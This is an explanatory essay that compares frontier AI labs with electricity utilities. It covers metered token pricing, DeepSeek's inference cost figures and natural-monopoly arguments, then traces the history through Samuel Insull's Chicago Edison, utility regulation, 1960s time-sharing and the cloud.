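# Frontier AI Labs as Electricity Utilities: Capital Spending, Metered Access, Reliability and Switching

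## The comparison and what it claims

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. They sell access to those models, most of which produce text and computer code on request. Commentators, and some people who run or have worked at the labs, often compare them to electricity utilities. A lab spends heavily before it sells anything, charges for metered use, and has customers who stop work when its service fails. A customer unhappy with one lab can often send the same request to another.

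The comparison of AI to electricity is older than the frontier labs' business. In *A New Kind of Mind*, the Wired editor Kevin Kelly (2010) imagined adding a little machine intelligence to existing processes "wherever we now apply electricity". In a later Wired article, excerpted in *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014), he described a "common utility" that would supply "as much IQ as you want but no more than you need". He expected it to be dull and almost invisible except when it "blinks off".

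### What Ng, Karpathy and Altman meant

Andrew Ng gave the comparison its best-known slogan in *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, a talk at Stanford's business school in January 2017, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that electricity had changed transport, manufacturing, farming and health care about a century earlier, and that AI was about to have "an equally large transformation on many industries", with hairdressing the best exception he could think of.

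Ng, who popularised the slogan, was making a claim about AI's effects. He did not discuss who would sell AI or how they would charge for it. The AI he had in mind was mostly supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a response, such as classifying an email as spam or not spam. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017) records him calling talent the scarcest resource, "because AI needs to be customized for your business context". So he was describing something quite unlike a utility's electricity, which needs no customizing because it reaches every socket in the same form.

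Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and run AI at the carmaker Tesla, quoted Ng's slogan in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students in San Francisco in June 2025, and applied it to the business structure of AI labs. He said a lab's spending on training is "kind of equivalent to building a grid". The lab then spends more to serve customers, he said, who pay for metered use and, like electricity customers, want short waits, reliable service and consistent quality. He compared OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between many models, to a transfer switch, which moves a building from the grid to a battery or generator. Several models had failed a few days before the talk, leaving people unable to work, and he called this an "intelligence brownout" in which "the planet just gets dumber".

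Karpathy also described where the comparison fails. Models are software and take up no physical space, so a customer can have six "electricity providers" at once. Training costs more than "some power station" and depends on fast-moving research and trade secrets, so he also likened the labs to chip factories. He thought that comparison was imperfect too, because software is easier to copy and change than a factory, and therefore harder to defend. He preferred to compare models to operating systems. He said a model is "not something that comes out of the tap as a commodity", because a growing body of tools and applications surrounds it. The market also has a few closed suppliers and an open alternative, like Windows and macOS alongside Linux. In his summary of the talk, he wrote that the labs distribute models "like utilities (for now)". He expected the "for now" to matter, because computing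 was also centralised and shared in the 1960s, before personal computers.

At an infrastructure summit hosted by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington on 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected labs to sell intelligence much as utilities sell power and water, to customers who "buy it from us on a meter" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He argued that demand was climbing steeply and that a lab without enough chips would have to turn customers away or let the price rise until only the rich could pay; failing that, society would end up rationing. He preferred to build enough capacity to avoid those choices. That meant paying for infrastructure well ahead of revenue, and he said he had "never seen any other industry quite like this".

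In the same interview Altman said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that, he admitted, "didn't quite work". Fortune (2025) had quoted him using it the previous July. The phrase fits poorly with the comparison to a metered utility, which charges customers by how much they use. Altman gave a partial answer in June 2026, according to 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*. He told a Stanford class that people would use more power if its price fell tenfold, and that AI would behave the same way. If so, a lab could cut its prices steeply and still increase its total sales. He added that the early power companies had marketed light at night, because few customers knew what electricity was for, and that AI had not yet found its equivalent.

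### From chips to tokens to revenue

A lab uses compute, meaning chips and the time on them, for training and inference. In training, a very large number of chips process data for weeks or months to produce a model, which is, in Altman's words, "just a file of numbers". Inference runs that file to answer a request. A customer's software usually sends its requests through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The lab bills by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, and counts tokens in both the request and the answer.

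The Chinese lab DeepSeek published unusually full figures for one day of inference, starting at noon on 27 February 2025. It ran its models on servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each and put the rent at $2 per chip per hour, or $16 per server. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the speeds. A server writing answers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, while each answer grew by only 20 to 22 tokens a second, so one server must have been working on roughly 700 answers at a time. That is about 53 million tokens an hour. At the R1 model's price of $2.19 per million output tokens, an hour's output was worth about $117, against $16 in rent. Other servers processed the customers' questions, for which DeepSeek charged R1 users $0.55 per million tokens, or $0.14 for text already stored from an earlier request.

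Over the day DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, at a cost of $87,072. At R1's prices the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, which is 545 per cent more than the cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* rightly calls the ratio theoretical, because DeepSeek charged less for its other model, V3, and did not charge for all the use it counted.

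The rent also leaves out what DeepSeek spent on making the model, a fixed cost that stays the same however much the lab sells. On these figures, a busy server made a million output tokens for about 30 cents on average. The marginal cost, or the cost of producing one more unit, depends on whether the lab has spare capacity. While a server has room, another answer costs the lab almost nothing, because the rent is due anyway. When every server is full, the next answer needs a new server. Power stations behave in much the same way, which is why both businesses care so much about the busiest hour of the day.

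A lab recovers its fixed cost from the gap between price and marginal cost, so it needs volume. Suppose a lab spent $1 billion on a model and then earned DeepSeek's full theoretical surplus, about $475,000 a day. It would need nearly six years to get its money back. Better chips widen the gap, at least until competitors buy them too. For the same R1 model, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.59 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 chip and $0.082 on its newer GB200 system, when each user receives 54 tokens a second. (Those figures pool input and output tokens, so they do not compare directly with DeepSeek's 30 cents.)

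Karpathy called training capital spending and inference operating spending. In accounting, capital spending buys assets that last for years, such as a data centre and its chips, while operating spending covers what the business uses up as it runs, such as wages, electricity and rent. A lab that rents its chips generally records the rent as an operating cost, whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. OpenAI rents much of the computing equipment that the comparison likens to a grid. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

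Comparing AI labs to electricity utilities also obscures what limits a lab's sales. A power station is expensive, and its capacity limits how much electricity its owner can sell. A model is also expensive to make, but the lab can copy it for almost nothing, so sales are limited by the lab's servers.

### Five claims

As a description of a business, the comparison makes five claims, and some of them could hold while others fail.

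Few people dispute that the labs need large amounts of capital before they can sell anything, and Altman's account of committing to infrastructure "so far in advance" supports this. The harder question is how long the investment keeps earning. A utility borrows against equipment that will earn for decades. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, which leaves very little time to profit from them. If so, a lab's spending on models looks more like a film studio's than a power company's, even if its data centres still resemble power stations.

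AI labs bill by the token, much as utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour. Rosalsky (2026), in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, notes that economists have also begun to use tokens to track the spread of AI through the economy. The token is a reasonable unit of work within a single model, because, as Karpathy explained, each one takes almost the same amount of compute, but it is not a reasonable unit for comparing models. A kilowatt-hour boils the same amount of water whichever station produced it, whereas Altman said that the cost of a token depends on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does. Two labs can charge the same price per token and present very different bills for the same job.

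Customers expect a utility to provide an uninterrupted supply, and people who rely on AI tools can come to expect the same. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published in October, Altman recalled the day when Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, went down at the company. He said staff had not quite forgotten how to write code, but the thought was "Whoa, what if you couldn't?" It is less clear whether the labs can meet this expectation. Electricity companies keep spare generating capacity for the worst hour of the year, whereas Altman told the Washington summit that OpenAI was "always" short of capacity and would stay that way unless it changed course.

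Comparing labs to utilities implies that suppliers are interchangeable. The Schneier on Security essay argues that "the models are basically commodities", since the best of them perform alike and competitors a few months behind give theirs away. Karpathy's transfer switch analogy assumes something similar, but his operating-system comparison suggests the opposite, because people rarely switch operating systems on a whim when their tools and habits are tied to one. Altman's view falls in between. He likened the discovery behind modern AI to the transistor and expected its principles to become common knowledge that would "fit on a T-shirt". He thought labs would still differ in how well their models fitted into customers' work and, perhaps most of all, in how much infrastructure they owned.

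The last claim is that the labs' position in the economy calls for utility law, under which a regulator oversees prices and terms of service, as American states came to do with electricity companies. The classic economic reason for such law is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the test as C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is cost and Q1 and Q2 add up to Q. A market can meet this test when fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low. Their example is a factory that could make all the world's ping-pong balls. A second factory would be wasteful, and competition would push the price down to marginal cost, so neither factory would recover its construction cost.

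Training a model once and running it many times looks like the ping-pong factory, and the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has the structure of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib say this camp's remedies include price controls and public alternatives to the private labs. Others draw on utility law for different reasons. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, calls the companies "transnational utilities" and wants governments to regulate them together by treaty. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues from the models' resemblance to electric infrastructure. Schneier on Security proposes that, if the markets abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government take them over and run their computing like a public power or water service. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence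 Will Be a Utility* interprets Altman's use of "utility" as a request for public money, because he and OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of government backing for the company's investments and then retreated. In Washington, Altman did not ask for a subsidy, but he did say that labs were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role" and that society should set the limits through the democratic process.

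Goldstein and Salib reject the monopoly argument. They say a rival does not need to match the leader's spending, because training an equally good model six months later costs a fraction as much. They also do not think a large user base locks in a lead, because progress now depends less on users' data and more on the virtual environments where models practise. They add that price regulation could discourage the investment that improves the models. Their answer to the monopoly argument is strong for buyers who can wait six months, but by their own count, buyers who need the best model today have only three suppliers, "maybe three and a half". There is also a tension in the comparison, because easier switching between suppliers weakens the monopoly case for regulating the labs as utilities.

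## Chicago Edison: how electricity became a utility

Like AI customers today, a hotel in central Chicago in 1892 had a choice of suppliers. It could buy electric light from competing companies or put a generator in its basement. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* gives three counts of the city's electricity companies at the time: just over 20 from the historian Thomas Hughes, "perhaps 30" from Samuel Insull, who ran one of them, and 45 from the writer John Wasik.

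Insull came from England to be Thomas Edison's private secretary and later ran Edison's factories. In 1892 he became president of the Chicago Edison Company, and by 1907 his company supplied almost the whole city. He had been asking for state supervision since 1898, and in 1913 Illinois set up a commission to supervise utilities like his.

### Buying out the competition

Chicago Edison at first charged for electricity as the gas companies charged for gas, metering each customer's use and charging the same for a unit at any time of day. In *The Electric City*, Platt (1991) puts its price from 1887 at one cent an hour for each standard lamp, or about 20 cents a kilowatt-hour (the energy that a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour). Large customers got discounts, and salesmen sometimes offered secret low prices to keep a customer from buying its own generator. Even well-off households found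 electric light expensive, and many used it in the parlour when guests came and gas the rest of the time.

Much of Chicago Edison's expense was in its wires. Edison's low-voltage system could reach only about a mile and a half from the station. The company's first 19 miles of underground cable cost $197,100, more than the station and its eight generators combined. In the business district, its cables increasingly ran alongside those of a larger competitor, Chicago Arc Light and Power.

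Insull took the job on condition that the directors would pay for a much bigger station and buy that competitor. They bought the competitor in early 1893 for about $2.2 million, roughly $1 million more than its physical property was worth. By 1898 Chicago Edison had made 15 such purchases for $2.7 million, nearly half of it for goodwill. It usually scrapped the equipment and connected the customers to its own lines, so it was largely paying to eliminate competition.

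City politics also helped Insull. Companies needed a franchise, the city's permission to run wires through the streets. In 1897 Chicago councillors granted a fifty-year franchise to a shell company, Commonwealth Electric, hoping that Insull would pay them a high price to buy it out. They later learned that he held exclusive rights to buy from American makers of electrical equipment, so Commonwealth Electric could not have bought the equipment for a power station. Insull bought the company for $50,000 according to *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005), or $170,000 according to Platt's table of purchases. In 1907 he merged it with Chicago Edison to form Commonwealth Edison, whose franchise ran until 1947.

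### Paying for the busiest hour

Insull's new station opened in 1894 and cut the coal burned for each kilowatt-hour from 10–14 pounds to 3–5, but prices stayed high. He found the explanation in Brighton, England, where he saw a meter invented by Arthur Wright that recorded a customer's highest rate of use as well as their total use.

Unlike a gas company, which could fill its tanks overnight, an electricity company at the time had no cheap way to store what it made. It needed enough generators for the busiest moment of the year, usually an early evening when shops and homes both had their lights on. The generators stood idle for most of the day, but the company still owed interest on the money it had borrowed to buy them. Platt puts interest at about 70 per cent of the company's expenses.

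Engineers measure this idleness with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use over the same period. Suppose a kilowatt of plant costs $100 a year, whether or not it runs, and fuel costs 2 cents a kilowatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so each kilowatt-hour costs 100 ÷ (8,760 × load factor) + 0.02 dollars.

| Load factor | Units sold a year | Plant cost per unit | Total cost per unit |
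|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 876 | 11.4 cents | 13.4 cents |
| 30% | 2,628 | 3.8 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 40% | 3,504 | 2.9 cents | 4.9 cents |
| 50% | 4,380 | 2.3 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 100% | 8,760 | 1.1 cents | 3.1 cents |

A single price per unit works badly with costs like these. Suppose a shop and a factory each need one kilowatt at the evening peak. The shop uses its kilowatt 10 per cent of the time and costs about $118 a year to serve, while the factory uses its kilowatt half the time and costs about $188. A company that charged both the same price would need 5.8 cents a unit to cover its costs, so the shop would pay $51 and the factory $254. If the factory could generate its own power for close to $188, it would leave, and the shop's price would have to rise to 13.4 cents a unit.

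A two-part tariff avoids this by charging separately for reserved capacity and for each unit consumed. At $100 a kilowatt plus 2 cents a unit, each customer pays the cost of serving them. Wright's version did this less directly. Customers paid a high price for a first block of units and a much lower price for the rest, and the size of the first block rose with their peak demand. When Chicago Edison adopted this tariff in 1898, the average household's price fell from 19.5 to 13.33 cents a unit. AI labs face a similar choice when they offer both flat and metered plans.

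Even a two-part tariff charges some customers too much. An ice maker that runs only at night adds nothing to the evening peak, so the company needs no extra plant to supply it. Suppose it uses the shop's idle kilowatt for eight hours every night, or 2,920 hours a year. The fuel costs $58.40. At 3 cents a unit, the ice maker pays $87.60, which leaves $29.20 towards the cost of the plant. The cost of the shop's electricity then falls from 13.4 to 10.1 cents a unit, and both customers are better off. Off-peak prices for AI follow the same reasoning.

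At an industry meeting in 1897, Insull's chief electrician, Louis Ferguson, suggested varying prices by time of day. Wright, who was there to explain his meter, did not immediately understand him.

### The search for daytime customers

Insull now wanted customers who used electricity when others did not. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, Platt says Insull offered cheap night power to ice companies and all-night restaurants. His salesmen also gave 10,000 electric irons to households that signed up, on the theory that nobody would give up electricity once they had it.

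Hundreds of elevators together made a fairly steady daytime load, because they rarely started at the same moment. A single elevator looked like a poor load to serve, since it needed a lot of power for a few seconds and then none. By 1901 the company supplied more than 400 elevators in the business district.

The largest potential customers were the streetcar and elevated railway companies. In 1902 they used more than three times as much electricity as all of Insull's customers combined, and they generated nearly all of it themselves. That year he signed up the Lake Street Elevated, which paid an annual charge for each kilowatt of its peak demand and less than a cent for each kilowatt-hour. It also agreed to pay for a load factor of at least 35 per cent, even if it used less. Other lines followed, and by 1907 transit took 56 per cent of the company's output.

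Between 1898 and 1908 the load factor rose from 30 to 40 per cent. On the illustrative figures above, that would cut the cost of a unit by about a sixth. Cudahy and Henderson report a much larger fall in price, from 20 cents in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909, so the load factor cannot explain the whole drop. Insull also installed steam turbines from 1903, and the improved models used about a third less coal per unit. The average price fell partly because much of the output now went to railways at bulk rates. Platt adds that coal was cheap and that the city had a large unmet demand for light and power, conditions that eventually ended.

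### Two sets of wires on one street

Insull thought that competition in electricity was wasteful because rival companies would duplicate each other's cables. Suppose a cable along a street costs $10,000 a year to own and maintain, and the street has 100 buildings. One company needs $100 a year from each building to pay for the cable. If a second company lays its own cable and wins half the buildings, each company needs $200 per building, and the customers get the same electricity as before. The street is a natural monopoly, and a price war would leave neither company able to pay for its cable.

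In his version of the argument, competition also made borrowing more expensive, because investors feared losing their money and demanded more interest. Then the companies merged anyway, and customers kept paying for the duplicated equipment and the expensive loans.

The argument is strong for wires but weaker for the whole business. Large buildings installed 121 generating plants of their own in 1900 and 107 in 1903, though only 17 in 1910. Insull's monopoly on electricity supplied through the streets also owed much to his purchases, his exclusive equipment rights and his luck with the city council. Platt argues more broadly that business decisions, public policy and consumers' tastes, and not technology alone, produced the regional monopolies.

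### The bargain

On 7 June 1898 Insull put his proposal to the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, of which he was president. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the text. Insull wanted one company to have exclusive control of each territory. In return, public bodies would fix its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". According to Cudahy and Henderson, the proposal also let the public buy the company out, but only at fair value. Insull argued that greater protection for investors would lower both interest and the price of electricity.

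He had other reasons for wanting a regulator. Short franchises had left Chicago's streetcar companies open to extortion by councillors and unable to sell long-term bonds. Cities were also building their own power stations, and municipal systems grew from about 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 a decade later. Most electricity executives disliked the proposal in 1898, but by 1907 they preferred a state commission to a city takeover, and their association endorsed the idea. Wisconsin extended its railroad commission's powers to electricity that year, and more than thirty states passed utility laws within a few years. The idea predated the speech. Bradley points out that Massachusetts had created a board of gas commissioners in 1885.

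Chicago's attempt at regulation shows how much a regulator depends on the company for information. In 1906, engineers working for the city council studied Insull's accounts for three months and accepted his figures, because checking them independently would have taken more time and money than the city had. Critics found that the company's lawyer had written most of the resulting ordinance. In 1908 the council voted 50 to 16 for a revised version that set maximum prices and allowed the city to order new lines into any district.

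Illinois created its utilities commission in 1913. SNAC's *Illinois. Public Utilities Commission* (2016) lists its powers over accounting methods, sales of shares and bonds, and rate increases. The Illinois Commerce Commission replaced it in 1921. CMAP's *Illinois Commerce Commission* describes that agency's job as securing reliable, uninterrupted service at reasonable prices while giving companies a chance to earn a reasonable profit.

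A utility with an exclusive territory has a duty to serve, a legal obligation to supply every customer in the area on equal terms. Without it, a monopolist could leave people with no electricity. Rates can differ between a factory and a household, but not between two similar households. Insull was happy to take small customers even without a legal duty, and told a colleague that he would sign up someone with a single 25-watt bulb if such a bulb existed. The duty matters more to customers a company would rather not serve. It applies only inside the company's territory, and many American farms had no electricity until the federal government intervened in the 1930s.

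### The regulator's formula

"Cost plus a reasonable profit" became a calculation, known as rate-of-return regulation:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital base)

Operating cost includes fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years it will last. The capital base is the money invested in plant and wires that customers have not yet paid back through depreciation. The allowed return is the percentage that investors may earn on the capital base.

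Suppose a company has a capital base of $1 million, operating costs of $150,000 and depreciation of $50,000. At an allowed return of 7 per cent, it may collect $270,000 a year, or an average of 5.4 cents a unit if it sells 5 million units. If nervous investors insisted on 10 per cent, it would need $300,000, or 6 cents a unit. This is why Insull argued that protecting a utility from competition could lower its prices.

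The formula gives a company less reason to keep its costs down, because it expects to pass them on to customers. The company may also build more than it needs, because its profit grows with its capital base. Bradley, who writes from a free-market position, traces this habit to Insull's speech and blames it for utilities' later support for climate laws that raised their costs. A regulator also has to decide what belongs in the capital base and how long those assets will last, which would be much harder for a frontier lab than for a power station.

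### The collapse of 1932

State commissions supervised the local electricity companies but not the holding companies that owned their shares. Insull set up one of these holding companies, Middle West Utilities, in 1912, and went on to buy electricity companies in more than thirty states. Bankers and the public lent freely, partly because regulated companies seemed safe.

Borrowing let a small investment control a large business. Suppose a holding company buys $100 of shares that pay $7 a year, using $20 of its own money and $80 borrowed at 5 per cent. After $4 of interest it keeps $3, a return of 15 per cent. A second holding company buys that $20 stake with $4 of its own money and $16 borrowed at the same rate, and keeps $2.20, a return of 55 per cent. Its $4 controls $100 of shares, but if the $7 yearly payment falls by about a third, the second company earns nothing. Estimates differ,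 but according to one that Cudahy and Henderson cite, Insull controlled at least half a billion dollars of assets in 1930 with about $27 million of capital.

When profits fell in the Depression, the structure failed. Middle West, which Time's *After Insull* called the "chief casualty", could not meet its debts, including notes due on 1 June 1932, and went into receivership. Cudahy and Henderson write that the collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, but a careful later count in their footnotes puts the losses at $638 million by 1946, or 24 per cent of what the public had held. Almost all the losses were in holding companies and investment trusts. Commonwealth Edison, the regulated company in Chicago, survived. Prosecutors charged Insull over the collapse, but juries acquitted him.

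Other groups had built similar pyramids. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* counts 53 utility holding companies that went into receivership or bankruptcy after the stock market crash. In 1935 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to reorganise them. The formula protected the local company's income but did not stop its owners from borrowing against it.

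### Separating power stations from wires

For decades a typical American utility owned both the power stations and the wires. By the 1970s larger stations no longer seemed to make electricity cheaper, which weakened the case for monopoly in generation. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers, and a 1992 law made it easier for generators to sell wholesale power across other companies' lines. Many American states and other countries later let power stations compete. The wires stayed regulated because rival generators can share one network, while a second network would mean a second cable down every street. Commonwealth Edison now mainly delivers electricity that other companies generate.

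### What makes a business a utility

Some of a utility's features come from its costs and others from the law. Chicago Edison needed a lot of capital and had a costly evening peak long before Illinois regulated it, so the two kinds of features need to be checked separately.

Features of cost and supply:

- Most of the cost is capital that lasts for decades, and the company must pay for it whether or not customers buy.
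- The company cannot cheaply store its product, so it builds for the busiest hour, and its average cost falls as the load factor rises.
- Customers buy a standard unit that is the same whoever produces it.
- One network can supply an area more cheaply than two.

Features of law:

- The company has an exclusive territory, or something close to one.
- It must serve everyone there on equal terms and keep the supply running.
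- A public body can inspect its accounts, and sets prices that cover its costs plus a limited return.

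## The computer utility: an earlier attempt, 1961 to 2010

In 1961, at MIT's centennial celebration, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes him saying that each subscriber would need "to pay only for the capacity he actually uses", and that some subscribers might sell services to others. Computers were then expensive and hard to program, and few people knew how to run them, so it made sense to share one. Karpathy has likened language models to the computing of the 1960s.

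### The electricity comparison in the 1960s

Martin Greenberger, who taught at MIT's School of Industrial Management, compared computing with electricity in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), published in the May issue of The Atlantic. He calculated that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night, or buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer, leaving out overheads. Computing was also as versatile as electric power. A supplier could not store it, so a computer utility would need enough equipment for its busiest hour, just as Insull's company did.

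Greenberger saw three differences between electricity and computing. Anyone could plug in a lamp, but most people found computers forbidding. A lamp or a motor does its own job once it has power, whereas a central computer did nearly all the work for the customer's terminal. And electricity is much the same for everyone, while a user steers a computation as it runs.

He was unsure whether the government should regulate such a business. Rival computer utilities could share the existing telephone network instead of laying duplicate wires, but each would have to write enormous programs to run its system. He thought this waste might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly", but weighed it against the effect of competition on "imagination and hard work". If the industry stayed private, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate it.

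The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published a book on the idea, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, in 1966. According to History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*, he described an online service whose supply would grow and shrink with each customer's needs and would seem infinite. The supply could seem infinite only as long as customers did not all want it at once. He also compared the service with the electricity industry and considered public, private, government and community versions.

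History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* quotes Manley Irwin, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, who in 1966 expected data centres to sell computing power to the general public within ten years. By 1969 General Electric (GE), which believed it had 40 per cent of the market, was counting on a forecast that in-house computers would become as rare as company-owned power plants within a couple of decades. The management writer Peter Drucker accepted the comparison with electricity but doubted that the computer utility would make much money. In *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility* (Drucker, 1967), he argued that the power station is "not where the money is", because the profit lies in the appliances that electricity makes possible.

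### Time-sharing

The technology behind these forecasts was time-sharing. A large computer switches rapidly among many people's programs, working on each for a fraction of a second at a time. People type and think so slowly that each of them seems to have the whole machine. A group at MIT under Fernando Corbató demonstrated a system in November 1961, and the first commercial services opened in 1965. Customers reached the computer by telephone from a teletypewriter in their office. They usually paid for both their time on the line, typically $5 to $15 an hour in 1980, and the computer's work.

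The economic case rested on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its price:

power = k × price²

Here k is a constant, so the cost of one calculation is price ÷ power, or 1 ÷ (k × price). A $1 million computer would do 100 times as much work as a $100,000 one, at a tenth of the cost per calculation. Time-sharing reduced this advantage because the computer spent much of its time switching between users. Greenberger reported that the overhead could multiply costs several times. Even if it tripled them, the large computer would still do a calculation for less than a third of the small one's cost.

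Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services*, a buyers' guide from October 1980, put the industry's revenue at $20 million in 1966 and about $3.5 billion in 1979. (History of Computer Communications gives the $20 million figure for 1968.) The later total includes remote batch processing, where customers sent in a job and waited for the results. By then, investors had been through a boom and bust. Shares in University Computing, a Dallas company, went from $1.50 to $155 in three years, but money became scarce in 1969 and dozens of time-sharing firms merged or closed.

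The service resembled a utility in several ways. Customers could buy more on a busy day and less on a quiet one, and Datapro advised them that they could use two or more suppliers at once to take advantage of price differences. Early networks had a reputation for being "down (out of service) more than they were up", but by 1980 only one customer in Datapro's survey rated reliability poor. Responses were still slow when too many people were using a system.

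The one or two giant suppliers that Greenberger described never appeared. By 1983 Datapro knew of about 450 suppliers and estimated that none had even a tenth of the market. The cost of programming did not lead to a monopoly either, because a company that had written a good program could sell copies of it to everyone.

### What small computers did to it

Between 1965 and 1975, integrated circuits cut the cost of computing power about a hundredfold. Between 1968 and 1972, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single department. This weakened the case for sharing a large computer. According to a 1973 edition of Datapro's *All About Remote Computing Services*, using a small piece of a large computer was "usually" cheaper than using all of a small one. Datapro described it as "still generally cheaper" in 1980 and only "sometimes cheaper" in the guide's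 1983 edition.

The 1983 guide put the industry's revenue at $4 billion a year, growing at 15 to 20 per cent, and reported no danger of collapse. Within a few years the business had nearly disappeared. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) blames the personal computer. Former managers gave much the same account at the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009). Mike Wyman of Interactive Data said that departments were the first to leave, moving to minicomputers. Nick Rawlings of National CSS, which had sold word processing and spreadsheets by the hour, thought personal computer software took the remaining business, since nobody would pay "even five bucks an hour" for something they could do at their own desk. At that price, three hours of use every working day would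 cost about $3,750 a year, enough to buy a personal computer.

Ann Hardy of Tymshare, another large supplier, said more briefly that Grosch's law "was repealed". Jeffery Stein, who ran a data services firm, added that customers had rented computing partly because they could not find people to run their own computers, and that this shortage eased as more people trained in the field. History of Computer Communications also cites the cost of telephone lines, which made time-sharing unprofitable beyond about a hundred miles. That seems less important, because customers in more than 400 American cities could reach Tymshare's network with a local call, and the industry kept growing for years.

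In Chicago, the central station replaced private generators partly because the generators stood idle for much of the day. Personal computers stood idle even more, but they still replaced the computer utility because they became cheap enough that a company could afford to waste most of their capacity.

Some suppliers survived by selling something a small computer could not provide. Interactive Data had databases that customers wanted and was still in business in 2009. GE's computing services business got about 85 per cent of its revenue from raw computing power in the early 1970s, but 32 per cent by 1980, when it was also selling software, consulting and private networks.

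### Carr and the return of the utility

Nicholas Carr revived the comparison in his 2005 article "The End of Corporate Computing" (reprinted on his blog, Rough Type, in 2015), which became his book *The Big Switch* (2008). He pointed out that in 1902 American companies had 50,000 private generating plants, while there were 3,600 central stations. Utilities' share of the country's electricity production rose from 40 per cent in 1907 to 80 per cent in 1930. Carr thought companies would give up their data centres in the same way, because fast networks could now deliver computing from a distance.

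His evidence was largely about load factor. One study of 1,000 corporate servers found that most used only 10 to 35 per cent of their processing power. Suppose 100 companies each need two servers on average, with a standard deviation of one, and each keeps five to be safe. Together they own 500 servers and use 40 per cent of them on average. If their busy moments are unrelated, peaks at some companies partly cancel troughs at others, so their combined demand averages 200 servers with a standard deviation of only 10. A shared supplier could offer the same safety margin of three standard deviations with 230 servers and use 87 per cent of them on average. The saving disappears if all 100 companies are busy at once, which is the problem Insull had on winter evenings.

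Carr also argued that computing suited the utility model better than electricity did, because a supplier could run the customer's software as well as the computer, while an electric utility could only supply power to the customer's appliances. He wrote that the industry was waiting for "a modern-day Samuel Insull", and listed IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun among the likeliest companies, with "Google and even Amazon.com" further down the list. By 2015 Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $8 billion and a profit margin of 21 per cent. That year Carr admitted to many mistakes but thought he had been right about the main point.

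### Six objections to the cloud as a utility

In *Cloud Computing and Electricity*, Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010) accepted that large data centres save money. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large centre, compared with about 140 in a medium-sized one. But they thought the comparison with electricity would mislead managers, for three technical reasons and three commercial ones.

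**Pace of change.** Electricity generation changes over decades, while computing was improving every few months, so customers would still need skilled people to manage it. This prediction has held up well, as companies that rent computing still employ engineers to choose, connect and monitor it. Carr had written that true utility computing would arrive only when an outside supplier met all of a company's computing needs, and few large companies have gone that far.

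Renting more computers does not speed up every job. If one hour of a ten-hour job has to run in sequence, the job will take at least an hour however many machines share the rest. The paper also cited the CAP theorem as proof that a database cannot be both consistent and scalable. The theorem actually shows that when the connection between machines fails, a database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. The paper concluded that the cloud would struggle with large transaction systems, which was too pessimistic. In 2012 Google described Spanner, a database that kept transactions consistent across data centres around the world.

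Their point about large companies has held up better. Intel ran its engineering servers at 90 per cent of capacity, so it had little to gain from sharing. Dropbox later moved most of its file storage from Amazon to its own equipment and reported saving about $75 million over two years. Insull had faced the same difficulty with factories that used power steadily enough to justify their own generators.

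**Distance.** Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back. That hardly matters for email, but it is far too slow for automated share trading, so firms in that business put their computers next to the exchange. Suppliers built data centres in many regions to serve most other customers, so distance affected where they built more than whether customers used the service.

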